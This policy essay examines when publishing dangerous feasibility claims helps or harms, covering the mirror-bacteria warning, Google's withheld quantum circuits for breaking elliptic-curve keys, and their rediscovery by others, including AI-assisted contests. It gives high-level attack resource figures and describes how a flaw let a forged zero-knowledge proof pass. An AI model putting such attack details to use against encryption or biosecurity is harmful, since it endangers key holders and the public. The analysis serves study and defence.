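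The warning mainly changed *V*, the value of success, in the builder's calculation, *pV* > *C*. Biologists in the field already believed they could eventually make a mirror bacterium. They now learned that it might kill them, so a project that could have made them famous had negative value. The warning raised *V* for anyone who wants to kill as many people as possible, but the cost, *C*, would stop almost all of them. Smith cites estimates of $500 million to $1 billion, which is at least 125,000 times what al-Qaeda budgeted for its biological weapons. A hostile state could afford it, but the bacterium would threaten that state's own people and crops as much as anyone else's.

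Nobody has a method for building mirror bacteria, so the writers had none to withhold. They did have to explain why the organism would be dangerous and name the components that governments should control, which also shows a builder what matters. They could have left most of this out if they had wanted only to warn officials, but then outside immunologists and ecologists could not have checked the argument, and biologists would have had to abandon their work on trust.

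Before the report's release, Esvelt ran a small experiment that bears on how long the danger might otherwise have stayed hidden. He gave twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, an hour each to predict what would happen if somebody released a mirror version of a common bacterium. Ten could use the web and Claude Sonnet 3.5, an AI model of the time, and two had only the web. He graded their answers against the report on a scale of 0 to 100. Those with Claude averaged about 28 and those without it about 43, while the old *Wired* article scored 36. Claude's answers had misled several participants into thinking that the bacterium couldn't grow.

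Esvelt then questioned the same model himself, trying not to give away the answer, and its summary scored 80. A smaller model scored 5 under the same treatment. Two people are far too few for a comparison group, and an hour is not long for somebody planning an attack. Still, the results suggest that a person looking for a new weapon in 2024 could easily have missed this one, so the report did give something away. They also suggest that a well-meaning biologist could have missed the danger just as easily. A person who knew what to ask could already get the right reasoning out of a 2024 model, and AI has improved greatly since then. The secret would probably not have lasted the ten to thirty years that most specialists expect the technology to take.

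Church, who signed the warning, thinks mirror bacteria could be built much sooner. He told Harvard Magazine that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work, and Smith says Church thinks mirror life might arrive within a couple of years. If so, the cost of building one is a weaker protection than the report assumed. Smith thinks the usual estimates also leave out how much AI might speed up the work. Neither point is a good reason for having kept quiet, because a shorter timetable also leaves less time to persuade the scientists who would otherwise do most of the building.

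### What the paper claimed

The paper appeared in *Science* on 12 December 2024 with 38 authors, including Adamala, Church, Esvelt, Glass, Relman, Szostak and the geneticist Craig Venter. Adamala and colleagues wrote that mirror bacteria would probably evade many predators and many immune defences in people, animals and plants. They could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species". The technical report made a more modest prediction with more confidence, calling it "plausible, even likely" that a sufficiently robust mirror bacterium would spread unchecked and infect an unusually wide range of hosts.

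Nobody has a mirror bacterium to study, so both predictions rest on what scientists know about ordinary bacteria and about single mirror molecules. In experiments, for instance, mirror proteins often fail to provoke antibodies. The authors called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and asked other scientists to look for errors.

They rejected two ways of making the research safe. The first was to design a mirror bacterium that depends on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but it might evolve out of this dependence, and somebody else could remove it. The second was to work in high-security laboratories, but these also have accidents. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and some farmland, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. The benefits looked small compared with these risks, because chemists can already make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria.

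The authors therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe. They also recommended that funders refuse to pay for work with that goal, and that governments consider monitoring purchases of certain mirror molecules. They asked for no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells, but they wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, which could be used to build a mirror cell.

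Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London and had no part in the work, agreed with the conclusion and called the publication "a role model of responsible science". The public hardly reacted. "It was shocking to me when nobody really noticed it," the bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh. Because so few people noticed, the attention hazard was smaller than the authors might have feared, but few voters were asking their governments to act.

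### Ting Zhu and other critics

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, runs a leading laboratory for mirror molecules. In 2022 he and a colleague reported mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genes into RNA. He says that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature, because the research may produce useful medicines. He wants guidelines for every synthetic molecule and organism that might threaten health, mirror-image or not.

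Zhu has an interest in keeping his field open, but he also knows better than almost anyone how hard the next steps are. The authors agree with much of what he says, including that the technology is at least a decade away, and they also want research on mirror drugs to continue. As with Fermi and Szilard, the disagreement is largely over what to do about a remote possibility. Zhu sees its remoteness as a reason to wait, while the authors value the delay because it gives them time to prevent the work before any company or laboratory depends on it.

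The practical dispute is over ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins. Adamala and others would stop before anyone makes a mirror version, because a self-replicating mirror cell would need one. Zhu replies that mirror ribosomes might produce drugs more efficiently than chemists can, and that they would still be far from a living organism. Neither side can point to an experiment that measures how far. A ban on mirror ribosomes would deprive Zhu's field of a possible way to make drugs. Banning only finished mirror organisms would avoid that loss, but might come too late.

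Other scientists doubt the danger itself, and some have called it inflated. They point out that certain sugars on the surface of microbes already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems can recognise both. Readers of Crawford's essay raised similar objections, and one put the chance that a mirror copy would be a meaningfully worse pathogen than the original at under 1 per cent. Hand's point about antibodies answers part of this, because an immune system has to notice an invader before it can make antibodies. But neither the recognition of certain sugars nor the failure to notice isolated proteins shows whether an immune system would notice a whole mirror bacterium in time. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, ranks the threat at about "position 382" on his list of possible harms to humanity, though he wants to see more study.

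Esvelt complains that nobody has made a serious attempt to refute the main hypothesis. This is partly because the decisive experiment would require building the organism. Researchers can still test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, and both the authors and their critics favour such work. The authors have committed in print to reconsidering if the results are reassuring.

### From prestige to stigma

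The 2024 paper changed what biologists were willing to say they wanted. Adamala and her colleagues dropped their work on mirror cells. "We're saying, 'We're not going to do it,'" she told The New York Times. In 2025, two of its authors wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped, and that they knew of no scientist who still had creating them as a long-term goal. By that November, Smith was saying that everyone who had previously declared that goal now opposed it.

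The mirror bacteria case is the best evidence in any of these cases that a public warning turned builders away, since some of the builders helped to write it. The evidence is weakened, though, because a scientist who still wanted to make mirror life would now be foolish to admit it. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, is Glass's description of what "pretty much everyone" in the field now thinks. Biologists can still say that mirror life is feasible without losing respect, because the stigma applies only to trying to build it, whereas the stigma against Drexler's assemblers discredited people who said they were feasible. Campaigners against superintelligence want the same kind of stigma as the one against mirror life, but their task is harder because no company was counting on mirror bacteria for its revenue.

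Scientists and officials met repeatedly after the warning. In February 2025 a group gathered at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had agreed 50 years earlier to limit their own research. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not be severely dangerous. The Institut Pasteur in Paris planned a conference for June, with others to follow in Manchester and Singapore.

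In September 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a two-day workshop. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the discussion without giving a verdict. Speakers disagreed about the threat, and one said that significant evidence for assessing it was lacking. Another thought it was too early to choose safety measures. Ellington, who had doubts about the danger, still suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

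Large institutions have mostly sided with the authors. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other philanthropies said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In a March 2026 brief on the risks, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers noted that progress on mirror molecules could make a mirror microbe cheaper to create. In November the research organisation RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which still puts the technology ten to thirty years away.

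These endorsements are less independent than they look. Sloan helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the non-profit that Smith directs and several of the paper's authors advise. The fund also asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. One of the RAND guide's five authors, Matthew Nicotra, had signed the original warning. These overlaps don't make the warning wrong, but a reader who counts the supporting institutions will count some people twice.

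The warning has brought a few people into work on prevention. Smith left his work on AI and biology within two weeks of hearing about mirror life in mid-2024. In late 2025 he estimated that only about ten people in the world worked full time on the risk. Research on protection has also begun. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that it may now be possible to detect mirror organisms. No one has reported a group that took up mirror bacteria as a weapon because of the paper, but only two years have passed, and such a group would try to stay hidden.

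## Quantum attacks on encryption, 2025 to 2026

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had no method to keep secret, because nobody knew how to build them. In March 2026, a team led by Google did have a method to withhold. It had found a way for a future quantum computer to break a common kind of encryption with far fewer computing resources, and it published the resource estimate but not the method. Two months later, an outsider published a method that needed about the same resources. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on partial disclosure, because the team stated exactly what it was withholding and one of its members later explained why the secret hadn't lasted.

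### Keys, qubits and estimates

Anyone who runs a secure website or owns bitcoin has a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private. Other people can use the public key to check that a message or payment came from the owner, but only someone with the private key can sign one. A thief who worked out the private key from the public one could impersonate the website or spend the coins. Doing so requires solving a mathematical problem that is supposed to take an ordinary computer far too long. In RSA, the older system, the problem is to find the factors of a huge number. In elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses shorter keys, it is to work out how many times somebody has added a point on a curve to itself.

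In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Quantum computers use quantum bits, or qubits, which are so easily disturbed that engineers expect to need hundreds of physical qubits for each reliable "logical" one. In early 2026 the leading programmable machines had hundreds of physical qubits and could run thousands of operations, far too few of either to break a real key.

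A resource estimate is a calculation of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break a given key, and how long it would take. Researchers count the logical qubits and the Toffoli gates, elementary operations that account for most of the running time, and use these counts to estimate the number of physical qubits. The result depends on the circuit, the list of operations the computer carries out, so a more efficient circuit can bring an attack closer without any change in the hardware. The estimate helps defenders judge how soon they need to be ready, and it also shows builders how small a machine would be enough.

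Post-quantum cryptography already offers a defence. It runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that no known quantum algorithm solves quickly. NIST, the American standards agency, has approved several such systems, and its draft timetable would forbid some older encryption systems after 2035. But replacing encryption in banks, phones and power grids takes years. Adversaries can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a powerful enough quantum computer, so replacing the encryption later won't protect messages they have already recorded.

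### Aaronson's warning

At the end of 2025, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, warned in his blog post *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that the people who estimate what it takes to break real encryption would at some point stop publishing. He added that "for all we know, that point may have been passed already". As a precedent, he recalled that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had sent their 1940 estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb only to officials, although Frisch had published openly on fission the year before. Aaronson called this warning the clearest he could give in public about the need to switch to post-quantum systems.

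One of his readers objected that any organisation able to build a large quantum computer could surely work out how to run Shor's algorithm on it. That is a good reason not to hide the algorithm, which has been public since 1994, but a weaker reason to publish every improvement. A circuit that needs a tenth of the resources might let a builder break keys years earlier, on a smaller machine.

Google already had such an improvement. In mid-2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at its quantum computing laboratory, found a way to attack elliptic-curve systems with a tenth of the resources. He often takes months to write up his results, so some of the delay that followed was ordinary. But this time he also met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing", as he recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He had published similar improvements before, arguing that defenders need to know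 what resources an attack requires.

Gidney doesn't expect a code-breaking quantum computer within a few years, but he puts the chance above 10 per cent and thinks that is high enough that anyone responsible for security should act on it. Rabi had made much the same argument to Fermi about a chain reaction. If the machine does come soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, won't have replaced their encryption in time, and publishing a better attack might help attackers more than defenders. As a compromise, Gidney and his colleagues agreed to publish a proof that the circuits for such an attack existed without showing them.

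### Google's announcement

On 31 March 2026, Babbush and Neven announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) that Google had two quantum circuits for breaking the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin and many other systems. One needed fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Either could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number previously estimated. The full paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), had co-authors at Berkeley, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the second-largest cryptocurrency.

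Google consulted the US government before publishing. Babbush and Neven said they were withholding the circuits to avoid giving "a roadmap for bad actors". They also worried about baseless scares. A cryptocurrency's value depends on people's trust, so an unsupported claim that somebody can break it is itself a kind of attack. Google therefore wanted others to be able to verify its estimate without learning how to carry out the attack.

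They modelled this on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw warns the maker privately and delays publication. Computer security experts reached this compromise after years of argument between people who wanted to publish every flaw and people who wanted to publish none. OpenAI and its critics had both drawn on it in their dispute over GPT-2. Some security teams, including Google's Project Zero, set strict deadlines so that a maker can't stall for ever. An international standard also covers the practice.

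Because no single company can repair Bitcoin, its users have to agree on a replacement and then move their coins to it. Babbush and Neven gave no date for releasing the circuits. The security company Trail of Bits pointed out in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* that current practice is to publish the details of a flaw about 30 days after a repair becomes available, partly because defenders need them. A zero-knowledge proof can show defenders that they should hurry, but it doesn't give them those details.

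### How to prove that a secret circuit exists

A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that a statement is true without showing them why. Trail of Bits gives the example of a public program that adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. The proof shows that somebody ran the program and got 5, but it doesn't reveal whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google's secret input was a circuit for adding two points on the curve, the step in the attack that takes the most computation. The public program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates. The proof shows that Google had a circuit that passed these tests within the stated limits. Random testing comes close to proving a circuit correct. A circuit that got one input in a thousand wrong would pass all 9,024 tests only about once in 8,000 attempts.

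The proof didn't cover the rest of the attack, but other researchers could work that out. A full attack repeats the addition about 28 times. Google had two addition circuits, and the one with fewer Toffoli gates uses 2.1 million per addition. The repeated additions would therefore use about 59 million gates, which leaves room for the remaining steps under the announced limit of 70 million.

Scientists have long looked for ways to claim a discovery without revealing it. A reader of Aaronson's blog mentioned Robert Hooke, who published his law of springs as an anagram and gave the solution two years later. An anagram can establish who had an idea first, but it doesn't show that the idea is right. Google's proof gave people reason to believe its claim, provided the program that checked the circuit was sound.

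### An open paper on the same day

Google's paper appeared within hours of one by a group from Caltech and Oratomic, a company that designs neutral-atom quantum computers. The group had found a way to correct errors with far fewer physical qubits. It estimated that as few as 10,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, or about 26,000 to finish within days. A year earlier, the best estimates had been in the millions.

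Oratomic published everything. According to *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (Ivezic, 2026), Oratomic explained that withholding the work would slow the whole field, and that credible figures give researchers and governments a better basis for planning than speculation. Oratomic also warned that further progress "may not be externally visible", because the remaining work is mostly on control and software inside laboratories.

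The two papers complement each other, since Google reduced the number of operations and the Caltech group reduced the number of physical qubits needed to run them. Someone planning to build a code-breaking machine would probably find the Caltech group's open paper at least as useful as the circuits Google kept secret, so Google withheld only part of what a builder might want.

Aaronson heard about both results early and again thought of Frisch and Peierls. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he reported that the cryptographers he most respects strongly disagreed. They told him that their field has decades of experience and that "the answer is that you publish". They added that if publishing terrified people still using vulnerable systems, perhaps it was time for them to be terrified.

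The cryptographers had a good reason to reject the comparison. Frisch and Peierls needed to persuade one government, which a secret memorandum could do, but thousands of companies and millions of users have to replace their encryption, and nobody can brief them all in private. Aaronson himself doubted that Google's secrecy would help much, because other groups now knew that a smaller circuit existed. Another of his readers recalled that in 2017 researchers announced an attack on a conventional encryption system without giving the details, and somebody else worked it out within a week.

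### A forged proof

In April, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's, though he hadn't improved the attack. The program that counted gates did not reject invalid instructions, and he found one that carried out a Toffoli gate without adding to the count. Another flaw let him erase a qubit's contents, which a real quantum circuit can't simply do, so he could design much of his circuit as if for an ordinary computer. His forged proof claimed 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original software accepted it.

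Google repaired the software, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But it had chosen this kind of proof partly to protect cryptocurrencies from baseless scares, and until April a skilled forger could have used a false proof to start such a scare. Trail of Bits observed that such proofs still require trust. People who would otherwise rely on physicists' judgement have to rely on programmers instead. Ryan could find the flaws only because Google had published the checking program in full, which is a fair argument for publishing everything except the circuit.

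### The secret comes out

On 1 June, in Gidney's words, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria had "put two and two together". In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, Schrottenloher (2026) gave complete designs for two circuits that need about as many qubits and gates as Google's. Ivezic (2026) calculated in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that the version with fewer gates used about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and roughly 10 per cent fewer gates.

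Schrottenloher found the main idea in Google's own publications. A few months before the announcement, Google researchers had described a way to multiply numbers on a quantum computer using less space. They developed it for a different algorithm, but multiplication is also the most resource-intensive step in adding points on a curve. When Gidney and his colleagues published their proof, they knew that readers of the earlier paper might make the connection. "To keep one secret, you have to keep another," he wrote. Protecting the circuits would have meant withholding useful work on an unrelated problem before anyone outside Google had reason to think it sensitive.

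There is no sign that Schrottenloher needed AI, but AI systems helped other people go further. Gidney says that Google's paper led directly to a public contest to improve the circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than a hundred people, working with AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex, posted improvements to a shared leaderboard. Entrants could build on one another's circuits and learn from one another's failures. A program scored each entry by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates. By 26 July, the best score was 86 per cent lower than the starting point and half of Google's.

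The contest's task was easier than a real attack's because it supplied one of the two points in a simpler form. When Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit for a real attack, its score was still about a third below Google's. They warn that the groups count resources differently, so nobody can rank the circuits exactly.

| Circuit for adding two points | Made public | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
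|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | March 2026 (limits only) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | March 2026 (limits only) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | June 2026 | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | June 2026 | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, adapted for a real attack | September 2026 | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

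The contestants also started from a technique that Google researchers had already published, and people steered the agents and chose which approaches to pursue. Coinlive reported a bolder claim by Sreeram Kannan, founder of a cryptocurrency company, that two students with AI agents had recreated about 80 per cent of Google's result in a weekend. Kannan was promoting a contest at the time, so the leaderboard's public record is better evidence. Still, AI agents do well at problems where a program can score every attempt, and Google had announced the score to beat and released software for checking circuits.

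Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote Google's paper, which announced that the best circuits should stay secret. Within half a year, he also co-wrote the account of the contest, which published better circuits.

### Gidney's three objections

Gidney had enjoyed publishing the proofs and warmly congratulated Schrottenloher, but he decided the approach had been a mistake. He gave three reasons, apart from the clues in Google's earlier papers.

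Announcing a secret creates an attention hazard by drawing people's attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thought publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems a hundredfold. The contest is good evidence of this hazard. Many contestants came from cryptocurrency companies and had a strong interest in knowing how soon somebody might steal their customers' coins.

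Just knowing that a solution exists can also help somebody find it. Gidney's example is the statistician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems after mistaking them for homework. Schrottenloher's success fits this objection, but he was already an expert on such circuits and had worked on another efficient design, so he might have succeeded without Google's announcement.

Gidney's last objection was that publishing a proof lets criminals and hostile governments know whom to threaten. Nobody could profit from kidnapping a Google researcher in 2026, because no machine could run the circuit. But he wrote that once such machines exist, it would be "idiotic" to announce that you alone know how to drastically reduce the resources an attack needs. This is a reason not to publish a proof, but someone with a dangerous secret could also avoid the threat by saying nothing.

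He concluded, "We should just publish openly." He was probably right about this problem, because the secrecy gained two months at most, at a time when nobody could have used the circuits anyway. The episode is much weaker evidence of how long a better-kept secret would last, because Google had already published the main idea and researchers in several countries were looking for improvements. A Chinese group posted its own efficient design within days of Google's announcement. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version.

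The episode is also a poor guide to technologies without a defence. Companies that heard the warning could start installing post-quantum systems, and an accurate estimate helped them decide how quickly to act. People cannot replace their immune systems, so publishing a method for making a new pathogen would not help its potential victims in the same way.

### The case for saying nothing

Marin Ivezic, a consultant who advises companies on quantum security, agrees with Gidney that openness is better, but he expects lawyers and government officials to conclude the opposite. In *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, he argues that Google's secret came out because the company had given other people a claim and exact numbers to work towards, whereas a laboratory that publishes nothing gives them no such target. He thinks full openness and complete silence are both stable, and that institutions will usually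 prefer silence.

There are precedents for keeping cryptographic discoveries secret. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. In 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers while designing one called DES. They strengthened DES against the attack and kept the method secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). Academics did not rediscover it until the late 1980s.

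Complete silence kept IBM's discovery hidden for well over ten years. Unusually, IBM could also protect everyone who used DES without telling them why. But nobody can quietly strengthen elliptic-curve keys against a quantum computer. Their users have to install something new, and many won't pay for that unless they know why it is urgent. Silence worked less well for GCHQ, because academics reinvented public-key cryptography within a few years and built the internet's security on their own version.

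Ivezic describes rules that could make silence more common. Since September 2024, American export controls have restricted sharing some quantum technology with citizens of certain countries, even inside an American laboratory. Two presidential orders of June 2026 speed up quantum research and the government's move to post-quantum encryption, and require some contractors to report flaws to the government. Ivezic wants any limits on publication to follow published criteria that favour disclosure.

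He also repeats rumours that at least two companies are already hiding results, though he says he cannot verify them. An outsider can't distinguish a laboratory that has found nothing from one that is keeping quiet. Flerov inferred a secret project from missing papers in 1942, but he noticed because nearly a whole field had disappeared from the journals at once. A few missing papers would be much harder to notice. Silence would also help fraudsters, who could invent breakthroughs and say they were classified. Ivezic suggests asking anyone who makes such a claim to produce a valid signature for a key that nobody gave them, which would prove the ability without revealing the method.

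Google had urged other teams to withhold their circuits, but few seem to have done so, and public papers have continued to appear. IonQ, an American quantum computing company, published a complete blueprint for breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures with 20,000 qubits in under 26 days. In October, the company Alice & Bob estimated that 22,593 of its qubits could break a common RSA key in three days (Ivezic, *Alice & Bob*, 2026). The same month, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described an addition circuit that needed only 893 logical qubits. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), a November paper, cites estimates of 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates for a full attack, well under half of Google's limit.

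### A warning without an explanation

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They did not say which. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum encryption at once. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, OpenAI and three other companies supported the move, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

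The agencies disclosed less than Google had in March, giving no figures and no proof. Even so, within hours Filippo Valsorda, an outsider who maintains widely used encryption software, had a plausible guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he noted that the NSA wanted operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves but still accepted larger curves and RSA as a stopgap. He inferred that somebody had found a serious weakness in the 256-bit curves. He also thought the attack would run on ordinary computers, because the agencies mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

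Nobody has officially confirmed this. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that one widely used 256-bit curve was broken, in the cryptographer's sense of the word. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advice. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But Valsorda's reasoning shows that such warnings are hard to keep vague, because defenders need to know what to replace and attackers can use the same list to decide where to look.

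If he is right, the case for temporary secrecy is stronger than it was in March. Google's circuits were useless without a machine that might be years away, but anyone with enough ordinary computers might be able to use the new attack. Secrecy has also had drawbacks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian warns that frightened companies may rush to replace their encryption without proper testing and cause failures in important systems. In a statement on 3 December, NIST urged organisations to speed up but named no vulnerable algorithm.

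Experts had much less trouble with a result that Anthropic published openly on 30 November. It concerned the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, so it might have caused more alarm than a weakness in systems already due for replacement. Outside cryptographers could read it, and according to Soghoian, they found it interesting but no threat to any encryption in use.

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA had already halted the AI companies' research on cryptography. The agency had also proposed that researchers on any future work hold security clearances and give it a "first look" at their findings. Breit's committee in 1940 had also read papers before publication, but scientists ran it, joined voluntarily and were interested in the results only to keep them from Germany. The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may sometimes prefer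 that nobody repairs a flaw. Soghoian thinks the restrictions are unwise and will not work, and he wants NIST to speak for the government instead.

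## Whether a claim helps builders or defenders more

Craig Gidney could recommend publishing attacks on encryption partly because a defence already existed and people needed a reason to install it. Nobody has a comparable defence against mirror bacteria, but the public warning probably reduced the danger because the scientists most likely to build them decided to stop. Both outcomes depended on how builders and defenders responded, which a researcher can only estimate before publishing.

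### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Nick Bostrom set out differential development in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), before the 2014 book that Sandbrink and colleagues credit for the idea. He began by arguing that governments probably can't prevent a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money, at least when it needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, because a few violations do little damage, but a single violation of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone.

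Bostrom concluded that governments should focus on how fast technologies arrive and, where possible, in what order. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective equipment to come before new biological weapons. He considered work neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country did it.

Sandbrink and colleagues recommended this as a policy to governments, charities and companies that fund research. In their original abstract, they added that the policy may still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread. They present it as one consideration in governing technology, not a replacement for the others. They later renamed the policy "risk-sensitive innovation", which is also the title of the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024).

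### If the technology is coming anyway

One objection is that holding technology back is pointless because nobody can stop it. Bostrom himself formulated a version of this, the "technology completion conjecture". Under this conjecture, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that possible technologies could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops.

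Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher and one of Sandbrink's coauthors, discusses the conjecture in a chapter of his own and still defends the policy. He argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually. If people had discovered vaccination before they began long sea voyages, the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that Europeans brought.

Sandberg also collected examples of bans. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and failed, because code crosses borders easily. But in 1995 governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and interest in such weapons now seems low. Sandberg found that bans work best when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people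 want it, and when one authority makes the decision. None of the bans he looked at was completely effective, but differential development only requires a delay.

Governments can also speed up the safer technology by subsidising early sales. Solar panels, a substitute for fossil fuels, fall in price by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever sold doubles, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 per cent.

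A more serious objection is that forecasters can't tell safe work from dangerous work. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him that his research had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing a stealth bomber.

Bostrom's own forecasts are another example. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence early because it could help people build defences against nanotechnology and other dangers. He acknowledged that superintelligence was dangerous too, but thought people would have to face those dangers eventually. By 2014 he was arguing that it might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Anyone who had followed his earlier advice would have sped up the technology he later warned about.

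Such mistakes are hard to avoid because of a problem that David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's risks tend to be hard to understand while they are still easy to control. By the time governments know what harm to expect, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change course. A feasibility claim can ease this problem if it comes early enough, as the warning about mirror bacteria did.

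Sandberg answers that forecasting is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Physicists knew that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so they could foresee the power of an atomic bomb long before they built one. Researchers who warn that a weapon or a new organism is feasible are usually worried about such a feature. Their predictions about who will act on the warning are less reliable.

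### A simple model

Let *B* be the chance that someone builds the technology, *R* the chance that a defence is ready in time, and *D* the damage if it isn't. The expected harm is then

*H* = *B* × (1 − *R*) × *D*.

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. If the chance of building (*B*) is 10 per cent, defenders' readiness (*R*) is 30 per cent and *D* is a million deaths, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.7 × 1,000,000, or 70,000 deaths. A researcher then announces that the technology is feasible, and defenders raise their readiness to 60 per cent in response. If builders ignore the news, expected deaths fall to 40,000. If the chance of building rises to 15 per cent, they fall only to 60,000, and if it rises to 20 per cent, they increase to 80,000.

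The claim does more good than harm only while it multiplies *B* by less than (1 − old *R*) ÷ (1 − new *R*). Here that is 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75. The limit depends heavily on how much defenders can do with the warning:

| Readiness before the claim | Readiness after | The claim helps while it multiplies the chance of building by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 1.08 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.75 |
| 30% | 90% | 7 |

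If the claim doesn't change the damage, *D*, then *D* cancels out of this comparison, so a researcher can't decide whether to speak just by showing how much damage the technology would do. Greater damage makes a wrong decision more harmful, whether the mistake is speaking or staying silent.

The starting value of *B* matters because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. If *B* is already 60 per cent, a claim can multiply it by at most 1.67, so raising readiness from 30 to 60 per cent is worth it whatever builders do. If *B* is 1 per cent, the claim might multiply it tenfold. So people who believe a technology is inevitable should worry less about a public warning than people who think hardly anyone would have built it. A warning can also lower *B*, as it probably did with mirror bacteria, and then it helps even if no defence is possible.

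### Who can use the information

The model doesn't predict how far *B* and *R* will move. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "offence–defence balance" for how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers relative to defenders, and they list the factors that determine it.

Publishing a claim probably helps attackers most when they are moderately capable. Very capable builders would have worked it out themselves, and weak ones can't use it. Al-Qaeda seems to have been too weak, since the warnings that Zawahiri mentioned in his memorandum gave it an ambition it couldn't carry out. The form of disclosure also matters, because finished tools are most useful to people with little skill, whereas a bare insight helps people who could almost have reached it themselves.

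Lewis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about biology. They think scientists can share even hazardous information that is easy to discover if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, because those attackers probably have it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may be held back by not having an insight that seems obvious to an expert.

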